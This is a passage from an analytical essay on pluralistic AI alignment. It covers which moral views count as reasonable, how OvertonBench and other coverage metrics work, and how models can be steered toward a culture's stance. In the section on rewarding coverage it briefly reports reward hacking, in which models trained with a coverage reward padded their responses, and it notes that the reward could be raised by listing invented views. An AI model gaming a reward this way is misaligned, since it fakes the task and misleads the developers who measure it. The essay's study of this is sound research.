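- Concepts are vague and have borderline cases.
- People's life experience affects how they assess evidence and values.
- There are considerations on both sides that are hard to add up.
- No institution can realise every value.

Several of these apply to the care-home question. "Last resort" is vague, and someone who has nursed a dying parent may weigh the loss of a job differently from someone who has been unemployed. On Rawls's account, whether a view is reasonable does not depend on how many people hold it, so a view held by 2 per cent of people can be reasonable and one held by 70 per cent unreasonable. If people with racist or sexist views reject a law against discrimination, their rejection does not count against the law.

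Political philosophy had already made a similar move away from counting who agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes how social contract theorists began with people's actual consent to government and then turned to what people would have reason to accept. They wanted to justify uses of power that went against people's wishes.

Rawls's account does not transfer easily to a model's advice, because he designed it for fundamental political questions and for officials and candidates for office. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he says that public reason seems implausible when applied to the "background culture", and advice about a parent's care is much closer to that culture than to constitutional law. His account would probably exclude none of the three answers to the care-home question, since people can hold any of them while treating others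 as equals. It is most useful for excluding views that deny some people equal standing.

Critics also say that Rawls put too many liberal values into his idea of a reasonable person. The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a less demanding standard, which counts the beliefs real people would be justified in holding after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting points. The usual objection is that this admits people whose ideas of justice differ so much that they might never agree on any rules. That matters less for the Overton target, because a model can list several views without choosing between them. But Gaus's standard would also let in more views that deny other people's rights. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues more broadly that public reason either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them.

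*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, role, expertise or accountability a decision materially affects. Frail parents would count in the care-home question even if a survey had reached very few of them. This definition is a better guide than a headcount to whose disagreement matters, but it doesn't settle which of the stakeholders' views are reasonable.

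### Four hard cases

The table applies a popularity test with a 5 per cent threshold, the evidence test and a safety limit to four hypothetical or historical cases:

| View | Popularity test | Evidence test | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common vaccine causes autism (false, but 30% believe it) | Include | Exclude | Exclude, if it covers medical falsehoods |
| People have strong duties to insects (2% agree) | Exclude | Include, if arguments count | No effect |
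| Slavery should be abolished (when few supported this) | Exclude | Include, if the assessors are fair | Might exclude it as dangerous |
| A wife needs her husband's permission to work (70% agree in one country) | Include | Disputed | Exclude, if it covers basic rights |

The vaccine claim gets into the window because it needs to pass only one test. Sorensen and colleagues may not have intended this. They also define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with, and they discuss the window for questions with no established correct answer. A developer who first checks for a correct answer would exclude the vaccine claim, but the paper's definition of a reasonable answer doesn't require that check. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel argues that disagreement alone is a poor guide to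 teaching about conspiracy theories, and that teachers need the epistemic criterion, though it isn't enough by itself.

A safety limit can't replace a check for truth, because many false beliefs pose no obvious danger. One example is the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old, although Tillson argues that creationism conflicts with much of science and can lead people into further errors.

Moral views often depend partly on factual beliefs, so excluding a false belief doesn't always exclude the moral view. Suppose a parent asks whether it is wrong to refuse a vaccine for their child. Some people say it isn't wrong because they think the vaccine causes autism, and others because they think such decisions belong to parents. A model can correct the factual claim and still include the view about parental authority.

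The insect case shows that the popularity test can miss views backed by serious but inconclusive arguments. It isn't settled whether insects can suffer, and there are so many of them that even a small chance could matter a great deal. The evidence test is meant to include such views. But philosophers have argued carefully for many positions that hardly anyone holds, and someone who asks how to get rid of ants doesn't want to read about all of them. The developer would need to decide how strong an argument must be for a view to count, which is much harder than setting a percentage.

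The most serious problem for the popularity test is that it would have excluded abolitionism until enough people had changed their minds. The result also depends on whom the pollsters ask. A poll of free citizens would have left out enslaved people, whose objections Bao and colleagues' definition would count. Tillson mentions philosophers who want schools to teach the moral claims the community agrees on, such as the claim that slavery is wrong. That rule works well today, but it would have failed wherever most people accepted slavery.

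The evidence test would have helped only if the people assessing the arguments didn't share their society's prejudices. Safety limits could have made matters worse. Bao and colleagues recommend applying hard limits, including legal ones, before dealing with disagreement. But American law once made it a crime to help people escape slavery, so a model with a strict legal limit might have refused to present the case for helping them.

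Overton believed that a think tank's job was to shift the window until previously unthinkable ideas became part of the debate, as Rebecca Brown explains on an Oxford ethics blog. Lehman says that without ways to debate unacceptable ideas, "we'll be stuck". The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* gives the example of tough penalties for drunk driving, which became law in all 50 American states after decades of advocacy. If millions of people ask a model for advice and it mentions only views that are already popular, the model could help keep the window where it is.

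The norm about wives passes the popularity test in its own country at any plausible threshold. If 95 per cent of people there agreed with it, it might even meet the definition of a correct answer. The phrase "across various backgrounds" makes this less likely, because women would have to agree too, but in some places they might. Whether the norm passes the evidence test depends on whether arguments from religion or tradition count as evidence, and people who accept those authorities will disagree with people who don't. Rawls's account excludes the norm much more clearly, because the norm denies women equal standing.

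Excluding the norm from the reasonable answers doesn't require the model to hide it. A woman who asks whether she should take a job needs to know if most of her neighbours think she must have her husband's permission, because they may punish her for ignoring them. The model can report this as a fact about the country without presenting it as a reasonable view. (Whether a model should adopt such a norm when a user asks for that culture's stance is a separate question.)

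### Five per cent or fifteen

Sorensen and colleagues don't say how large a "significant swath" is. The choice changes which care-home answers a user sees:

| Population | 5% threshold | 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Country A (60/30/10) | All three | Acceptable; last resort |
| Country B (10/30/60) | All three | Last resort; wrong |
| Both pooled (35/30/35) | All three | All three |

With a 15 per cent threshold, users in country A never learn that some people there think the move is wrong, and users in country B never learn that some people there think it is acceptable. Pooling the countries restores both answers, but only because the countries are the same size. If country B had less than a tenth of the combined population, "wrong" would fall below 15 per cent in the pool, even though six in ten people in country B hold that view.

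The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the answers. Suppose the 30 per cent who answer "only as a last resort" split evenly into three groups. One would allow the move only if the parent is unsafe at home, another only if the family can't afford a carer, and another only if the parent agrees. If researchers count these as separate views, each has 10 per cent and falls below the 15 per cent threshold, so the second most common answer in country A is excluded even though nobody has changed their mind.

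Small samples add chance errors to this. If 10 per cent of a population hold a view and a researcher asks 30 people, the view has about an 18 per cent chance of reaching a 15 per cent threshold, and about the same chance of missing a 5 per cent threshold. With 100 people, these chances fall to about 7 and 2 per cent respectively. The same problem affects anyone who estimates a window from people's votes.

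### When equal space misleads

Even if a developer includes the right views, a response that gives them all equal space can mislead the user. Researchers call this false balance, and the standard study of it concerns climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. They classified how 340 of these articles covered the human contribution to warming:

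| Coverage | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Scientists already agreed strongly that people were contributing to the warming, so more than half of the articles gave readers a false impression of the science. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research that calls balance "a surrogate for validity checks", which reporters often lack the time or expertise to do. A developer who lists every popular view takes a similar shortcut. Newspaper coverage later improved, and by 2005 and 2006 it no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*.

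The meaning of false balance is less clear for moral questions. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thinks equal weight checks bias on political or social issues and causes problems only on scientific ones. But they also measured balance in coverage of what to do about warming, and classed 78 per cent of it as balanced, according to ScienceBlog. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in reporting of the science, but criticises the study for conflating what the science says with what ought to be done.

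This criticism seems right. Climate science can predict the effects of a mandatory limit on emissions, but whether those effects justify the cost also depends on values, such as how much people today owe to future generations. The same distinction applies to the care-home question. If good studies found that care homes don't shorten residents' lives, giving equal space to the claim that they do would be false balance in this sense, but giving equal space to the view that a parent's claim outranks a job would not.

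Equal space could still make a user think opinion is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state the support for each answer, or how certain it is. Stating support works well when there is a good survey, but nobody has surveyed most of the questions people ask. For those, the model would have to estimate the support, and Meister and colleagues found sizeable errors in such estimates. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that the models of 2024 struggled to express support or certainty.

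The more basic limit is that the level of support for an answer doesn't show whether it is right. Telling a parent that 30 per cent of people think a vaccine causes autism is accurate but makes the claim sound like a serious possibility. Telling someone that 2 per cent of people believe in strong duties to insects may lead them to dismiss a good argument. Stating how certain an answer is would solve the problem for the vaccine, because the evidence against the claim is overwhelming, but there is no agreed way to measure certainty about duties to insects.

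### One global window or many local ones

A developer with users in many countries could count the same range of moral views as reasonable for all of them. The best reason to do so is that people could then learn about views that are rare or suppressed where they live. A woman whose neighbours think she needs permission to work would see that many people elsewhere disagree. A single range also suits families who live in more than one country, and the developer wouldn't have to guess where a user is or which community they belong to.

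But a global headcount is unfair to people in smaller countries. A view held by 60 per cent of one country and nobody elsewhere reaches a global threshold of 5 per cent only if that country has at least a twelfth of the world's population. Only India and China are that large. Such a threshold would therefore exclude many views that most people in a smaller country hold, including harmless ones about family, food or burial.

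Local windows avoid this and are closer to Overton's idea, which was about what a particular public would accept. They also make responses more relevant, because users don't have to read about positions that nobody around them takes seriously. However, they give local majorities too much power. In the example of whether a wife needs permission to work, a local window would include the norm that she does, and might exclude the view that she doesn't if few enough people there held it.

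A developer could also combine local windows. One rule includes a view if it passes the threshold in any country, and a stricter rule includes it only if it passes in every country. For the care-home question with a 15 per cent threshold, the looser rule includes all three answers, while the stricter rule includes only "last resort". The stricter rule becomes unworkable as the developer adds countries, because each new country can remove answers but never restore them.

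The looser rule protects small countries and lets users see what people elsewhere think. It also admits any norm that passes the threshold in a single country, however harmful, so it needs a firm limit on views that deny people's basic rights. That limit would have to be the same everywhere, because if each country set its own, those where such views are common could choose a weak one. The rule would also exclude a view like early abolitionism if too few people in any country supported it, so the developer would have to include some views on the strength of their arguments alone. This combination seems better than relying only on a threshold of support, whatever its level, but the developer would have much more to justify.

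## Measuring and training coverage of reasonable views

Once a developer has decided which moral views are reasonable, someone has to check whether a model's responses include them. This is harder than comparing two sets of percentages, because the responses are written in prose and readers can disagree about whether a paragraph states a view or only mentions it.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani split the check into two measures. Let H be the set of views that people in the reference population hold or find defensible, and R the set of views in the model's response:

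Coverage = |H ∩ R| / |H|

Validity = |H ∩ R| / |R|

Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the response. Validity is the share of the response's views that people actually hold or would defend. If the care-home question has three reasonable views, four possible responses score as follows:

| Response | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" only | 0.33 | 1 |
| "Acceptable" and "only as a last resort" | 0.67 | 1 |
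| All three views | 1 | 1 |
| All three, plus seven that nobody holds | 1 | 0.3 |

A developer who rewarded coverage alone would give the last two responses the same reward. In practice, padding a response with extra views would usually increase the reward, because the model isn't given the list of views, and each view it adds can raise coverage but never lower it.

Both measures also depend on counting views correctly. Suppose the list of people's views includes "fine if the family needs the income" and "all right when the job pays the bills" as separate entries, though they express the same view. The list then has four entries instead of three, and a response that gives only the permissive view scores 0.5 instead of 0.33. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that restates opinions from an online debating site in several ways, reports that leading models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints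 in a discussion.

Improving one measure can worsen the other. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 on the task of finding new uses for everyday objects, average coverage of human responses rose from 0.21 to 0.50, but the share of model responses that resembled any response in the human sample fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

That fall is less worrying given that a second group of people scored only 0.90 on the same measure, because they thought of things that the first group happened not to mention. The same can happen with moral views. If 2 per cent of a population hold a view, a sample of 60 people will miss it about 30 per cent of the time, and when it does, a model that correctly includes the view will get a lower validity score. A low score is therefore a reason to check the extra views with more people, since the model may not have invented them.

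### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold the views decide whether a response covers them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, works in six steps:

1. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. They began by writing their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
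2. Each person read responses from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. (The earliest participants voted on statements from a pilot study or ones that a model had written.)
4. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
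5. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented".
6. A model's coverage of a question is the share of viewpoints its response covers, and its OvertonScore is the average over all the questions.

Fifteen of the questions are about American politics. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries asked chatbots. One of these, whether children should look after their parents in old age, is close to the care-home case. Others, such as whether there are aliens, aren't moral questions, so the scores measure coverage of opinions in general.

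One of the political questions asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose a response covers two of them: that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence, held by about 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 per cent. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. Here, that score is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these two scores on this question. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

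### Viewpoints with one holder

The mixed position on gun control belongs to about three people, and some viewpoints in the benchmark have even fewer holders. The grouping software could create groups of one, and the published scores show that it did. On gay conversion therapy, for example, it found 13 viewpoints among what must have been 61 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of these viewpoints, for a score of 0.15, and o4-mini covered five, for a score of 0.38. That made o4-mini's score two and a half times as high, although 53 participants held the viewpoints it covered and 50 held the ones Claude covered.

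On two other questions the software found 17 and 19 viewpoints among about 60 people. Some of these are probably versions of the same position, since participants approved of 49 per cent of the statements from other groups, compared with 85 per cent of those from their own. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the method may be picking up fine differences between similar views. If so, the unweighted score can count one position several times.

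The weighted score avoids most of this problem, and I would trust it more for comparing these models. But it barely penalises a model for leaving out a small minority, and the Overton target is partly meant to include such minorities. A better solution would be to ask several hundred people each question and count a viewpoint only if more than a handful of them hold it.

### What the models scored

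The table shows the scores after a statistical adjustment for differences between questions:

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 others | All 60, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
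| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

All eight scores in the first column lie between 0.35 and 0.42. Only Gemma's differs significantly from the average, so the order of the others means little. The order also depends on the questions, since DeepSeek V3 came last on the political ones and first on the rest.

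The models did better than a response that covered exactly one viewpoint per question, which would score 0.169. But a response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored below that, so they often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view.

Part of this may come from how the benchmark decides whether a response covers a view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but in practice they require an average rating of 4. If six of a view's ten holders rate a response 5 and the other four rate it 2, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8 and the view counts as missed. A view with only one holder counts as covered if that person gives the response a 4.

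The cut-off also affects the ranking. When the researchers tried cut-offs between 3.6 and 3.9, the same three models stayed on top, but nearly one in five pairs of models typically switched order. The researchers call the rankings highly robust, which seems too strong.

If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, or 0.768 weighted. This is the study's best estimate of a ceiling for these models, and it suggests that nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight models' responses. But nobody has read a response that combines the best parts of all eight, and people might rate it lower than the separate responses because each person's view would take up less of it.

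### Representation and perceived neutrality

A response can seem neutral to readers without representing many of their views. "This is a personal decision, and every family is different" takes no side on the care-home question, but it leaves out the view that duty to a parent comes before any job.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared neutrality and coverage directly. The 15 political questions come from an earlier study, Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of responses and judged which way they leaned. Seven of the eight models appear in both studies, and people saw all seven as leaning towards the Democrats to some degree. The correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41, so the models that seemed more slanted tended to cover more viewpoints. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, and Model Slant ranked it the second most slanted.

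The paper describes this as a potential trade-off. With only seven models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, which is too wide to establish one. It is safer to conclude that a developer who has made a model seem neutral still has to measure its coverage separately.

### An automated judge

Asking 1,208 people about every new version of a model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each person, they gave Gemini the view the person had written and their ratings of seven responses, and had it predict their rating of the eighth. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction.

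The researchers then used the predicted ratings to score the models on the political questions:

| Model | Score from people | Rank | Score from judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
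| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and judge scores as evidence that the judge is a practical substitute for human raters. But the rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh.

The reported figure is so much higher because the researchers replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven models kept theirs in every comparison. After each replacement, they recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking with the fully human one. They then averaged the eight correlations. Doing the same with the scores in the table gives 0.88 or 0.90, depending on how one breaks a tie.

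A judge that guessed at random would also do well on this test. With eight models, moving one of them k places while the others keep their order lowers the rank correlation from 1 by (k² + k)/84. If the judge placed each model at random, the average correlation would still be 0.84, so the 0.88 is almost no evidence that the judge is accurate. The 0.26 is imprecise because it rests on only eight models, and the judge may be better or much worse than it suggests.

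Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down a set of candidate models before testing the remaining ones with people. This limits the effect of the judge's mistakes, but there is little evidence that the screening helps. The judge's top six models include five of the people's top six, while a random choice of six would include 4.5 on average.

Using the judge as a training reward would be much riskier, because training would push a model towards whatever made the judge overrate Claude's responses, and nobody has identified what that was. The judge also needs example ratings, which exist only for the benchmark's 60 questions. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, Gemini's average error was 0.64 with the examples and 1.05 when it saw only the person's written view. To train on thousands of new questions, a developer would have to use the less accurate version without examples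 or collect many more human ratings.

### Several short answers or one long one

Developers may already be moving models towards the Overton target without intending to. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta. They asked each version 434 short questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify every response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

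The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model mostly gave both sides, and did so more consistently. Its responses were about 11 times as long, and the average vocabulary overlap between two responses to the same question was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

In the care-home case, this would be like replacing a model that gives one of three answers each time with a model that always discusses all three. If researchers compare only samples of responses, the second model looks less diverse, even though each user learns about more views. This complicates the earlier finding that post-training narrows a model's answers, because post-training can move a model away from the distributional target and towards the Overton target at the same time.

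Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful information, using a second set of 50 open-ended questions. Base model responses that contained something missing from the chat model's response tended to be unhelpful. But GPT-4 judged both what was missing and what was helpful. If it rated blunt statements of unusual views as unhelpful, losing those views would count as an improvement.

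"Both" is also a crude measure of coverage, because a response with one argument on each side passes even if people hold six positions. And presenting both sides can create false balance, as it would for one of the 434 questions, which is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

Base models produced responses very similar to those of the chat models when the prompt included a few suitable examples and hints about the content. So the base models could already write in the chat models' style, and post-training mainly made it the default.

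### Rewarding coverage directly

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train small models to cover many perspectives even when the user doesn't ask for them. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each containing a list of perspectives and a prose summary for the user. Software scores each list, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

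The reward has three parts:

| Part | What the software measures | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the reference perspectives that the list matches | 1.5 |
| Uniqueness | Share of the listed perspectives that are distinct | 0.3 |
| Format | Correct layout, with a penalty for near-repeats | 0.2 |

A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the software compares the vectors to find matches. It accepts a pair only if each sentence is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It then removes both sentences, so one vague sentence can't count as a match for several references. On test situations with five reference perspectives, a model trained with this rule scored 54.6, and one trained without it scored 39.4.

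The uniqueness reward discourages the model from padding responses with repetition. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues describe as reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Adding the reward made the length level off and left coverage about the same. Increasing its weight further made coverage worse, and the score on the same test situations fell to 43.7 when uniqueness counted as much as coverage.

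But the reward doesn't measure validity, so it penalizes a model for repeating itself but not for making up views that nobody holds. Suppose the care-home question has five reference perspectives. A response that lists five distinct perspectives, three of which match, scores 1.7 in total: 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. If the model adds seven more distinct perspectives that match nothing, the total is still 1.7, although validity falls from 0.6 to 0.25. If one of the seven happens to match a fourth reference, the total rises to the maximum of 2.0.

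One of the published responses suggests that repetition gets through as well. The trained model lists 13 perspectives on stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. Four of them are the rule of law, the right to property, the duty not to steal and the duty to uphold the law, which a reader would probably count as two objections. Another is that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials, which few people would think of as a main consideration.

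### Where the reference perspectives came from

A ChatGPT model wrote most of the reference perspectives that Fu and colleagues often call human. The perspectives come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations. The model listed values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, and people then reviewed the lists. The reviewers could reject bad suggestions, but the coverage score can't detect whether the lists leave out views that people hold. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

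The lists for 16,123 of the 31,028 situations also contained at least one redundant perspective. The researchers removed duplicates using software and another language model, Qwen3-14B. Where this left only three or four perspectives, Qwen3-14B wrote new ones to bring the total to five, and people checked them. Filling a quota this way makes a model more likely to learn to find five perspectives even where people hold only two or three.

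The researchers tested the trained models on new situations from the same collection and on OvertonBench. The first test, which they took from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), uses a classifier to estimate whether a response implies each reference perspective. The table compares models that received a prompt asking for multiple perspectives with the same models after training:

| Model | New ValuePrism situations (out of 100) | OvertonBench, modified judge |
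|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Alibaba) | 24.1 → 43.9 | 0.295 → 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Alibaba) | 27.2 → 46.7 | 0.326 → 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 21.2 → 45.6 | 0.394 → 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 27.3 → 47.2 | 0.337 → 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), prompt only | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the first test, all four small models beat GPT-5.4, which is far larger. But they had trained on thousands of lists in the same style as the test's references, so they had learned what kind of perspective to produce. The prompt for the untrained models suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. These fit poorly with the references, which were about values, rights and duties. On OvertonBench, where the views came from people, the gains from training were much smaller and GPT-5.4 was ahead.

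These OvertonBench scores aren't comparable with the original ones. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, gave it no example ratings, and changed its instructions. The original judge predicts how well a person would feel the whole response represents them, while the modified judge checks whether the response contains at least one clear and meaningful perspective that matches what the person wrote. GPT-5.4's score of 0.441 is therefore not evidence that it covers more views than DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.417 with human ratings.

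The researchers made the change for a sensible reason, arguing that the original instructions favour one-sided responses. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might give a 5 to a response that argues only for that view and a 3 to one that presents it fairly among five others. If people rate responses this way, OvertonBench partly penalises the behaviour that the Overton target requires. But nobody has compared the modified judge's scores with people's own ratings. The paper presents the new version as an adjusted setting rather than a replacement for the original benchmark, which seems right.

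### Taking views from existing discussions

PluralEval, a benchmark by Mundada and colleagues (2026), takes its views from existing discussions between people. According to Yang and colleagues, the method splits these discussions into single opinions and groups similar ones. A language model then judges which groups of opinions a response expresses.

This method takes its views from people, unlike the ValuePrism lists, and does not require recruiting 60 participants for each question. Discussions can also contain views that a researcher would not have thought to ask about. But as with the Reddit verdicts, the views come only from people who chose to comment. The scores also depend on a language model's judgements of whether a response expresses a view, which need checking against human judgements.

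Breaking comments into single opinions may also lose the connections between them. Someone might write that a care home is acceptable, but only because her father asked for it and her brother refuses to help. A response could mention the father's wishes in one paragraph and the brother's refusal in another, and match both opinions without stating her position.

### Views in their holders' own terms

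A response can mention a view in a way that its holders would reject. People who think it is wrong to move a parent into a care home might say that parents who raised a child are owed care in return. The sentence "Some people from traditional backgrounds feel guilty about care homes" presents their moral claim as a feeling and attributes it to their upbringing. Software that compares sentences by similarity could easily treat the two statements as the same view, since both connect care homes with wrongdoing and family.

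Human ratings are the best protection against responses that distort people's views, and the strongest reason to prefer OvertonBench to the automated methods. A person who finds their view distorted can give the response a low score. But the ratings don't show why someone gave a low score, so a developer can't tell a distorted view from a missing one. Asking people to mark and correct the sentence closest to their view would help.

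The choice of raters also limits which views count. Although PRISM's questions come from many countries, OvertonBench's participants all lived in the United States and spoke English. About 60 of them determined the range of views on whether children should look after elderly parents. A response could score 1.0 on that question and still omit a view that most people in another country hold.

Translation does not solve this. Fu and colleagues translated their test prompts into Chinese, and the trained models still did better than the untrained ones. This shows that the skill carries over to another language, but the test measured the responses against the ValuePrism perspectives, not views collected in China. Testing coverage for Chinese users would require asking people in China what they think and whether the responses represent them.

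### When the user has to decide

A response that covers every reasonable view may not help someone with a frail parent and a job to keep decide what to do. OvertonBench's participants wrote down their own view before reading any responses, so their ratings measure how well the models represented people who already had an opinion. The study did not test whether the responses would help undecided people.

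Fu and colleagues measured helpfulness, but the ratings came from GPT-5.4. The trained Qwen3 8B averaged 4.7 out of 5 across helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. Yet one of the group's sample responses, on playing video games when there is no work to do, covers ten perspectives, including the right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society, without helping the reader decide which of them matter when there is no work to neglect.

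A friend who knew the three care-home views would probably first ask what the parent wants, whether the family could afford a carer, and whether the employer would allow shorter hours. The answers would make some views more relevant than others. A model that asked the same questions and then focused on the more relevant views would be more useful to that person but could score lower on coverage.

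A developer can reduce this conflict by having the model briefly state each view and the facts it depends on. For example, the user can check whether the move is a last resort by looking at what the family has already tried. The view that a parent's claim outranks any job doesn't depend on what they have tried, so the user still has to decide whether to accept it.

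## Training and testing a model to adopt a culture's stance

Under the steerable target, the user chooses the point of view. Someone can ask how people in country B see the care-home move, and the model has to represent their view accurately. A developer can check the answer against survey data. But "country B's view" has several meanings, and each requires a different answer.

### Four meanings of a culture's stance

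In country B, 10 per cent of people call the move "acceptable", 30 per cent say "only as a last resort" and 60 per cent call it "wrong". Suppose also that the law there allows the move once a doctor certifies that the family can't cope at home.

| Meaning of "country B's stance" | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Its most common answer | "Wrong" |
| Its full distribution | "Wrong" six times in ten, "only as a last resort" three times, "acceptable" once |
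| Its official norm | "Only as a last resort" |
| The reasons its members give | An argument, such as that children owe care to the parents who raised them |

The most common answer is the easiest stance to test, because each question then has one correct reply. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can reproduce what is taken to be a country's dominant norm and still fail to reflect substantial disagreement there. In this example, only three in ten people agree with the official norm. A country can also have more than one official norm, since its main religion may forbid what its law allows.

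Reasons matter most when the circumstances change. If people in country B answer "wrong" because its care homes neglect their residents, a faithful model should answer differently about a well-run home, but not if they answer "wrong" because they think children owe their parents care. A survey that records only the answers can't show whether a faithful model should change its answer.

### Speaking, reporting and advising

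The user's request also sets the model's role. An answer written as a member of country B might include, "I could never leave my mother with strangers." A report of what members think would give the three percentages. Advice to a user from country B might include a warning that relatives will probably object, followed by a question about what the parent wants.

A country's data can mislead a model most when the model is giving advice. A user who mentions coming from country B has a four in ten chance of not thinking the move is wrong, and hasn't asked for the majority's opinion. If the model relies on their nationality to tell them the move is wrong, it is guessing their values.

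Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether a model's answers change depending on whether its role is to advise a person, play that person or answer questions about them. They point out that the role shouldn't change answers to factual questions. For example, a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive whichever role the model takes. On questions of value, they found that the role made a large difference.

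### The steering gain

The usual measure of success is the steering gain, the distance from the culture's data before steering minus the distance after it. Suppose an unsteered model answers the care-home question with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Its total variation distance (TV) from country B is 0.6. The table shows two ways of steering it:

| Model's shares (acceptable, last resort, wrong) | TV from country B | Steering gain |
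|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.6 | – |
| First method: 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second method: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both methods halve the distance. The first gives the right majority answer but drops the view that the move is acceptable. The second keeps every view but still calls the move acceptable more often than anything else. The first method suits a developer who wants the most common answer, but neither is good enough for one who wants the full distribution.

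The gain also depends on where the model starts. The same unsteered model is only 0.1 from country A, so no method could gain more than 0.1 there, while a perfect method would gain 0.6 in country B. Researchers should therefore report both distances as well as the difference. They should also judge a method by its fidelity to the named group, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, and not by whether the output changes.

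### Four further tests

A gain on one prompt and one set of questions could come from luck or memorised answers, so researchers need further tests, such as paraphrasing the instruction. "Answer as a typical person from country B" and "Give the answer a typical person from country B would give" mean the same thing, so a reliable model should respond to both the same way.

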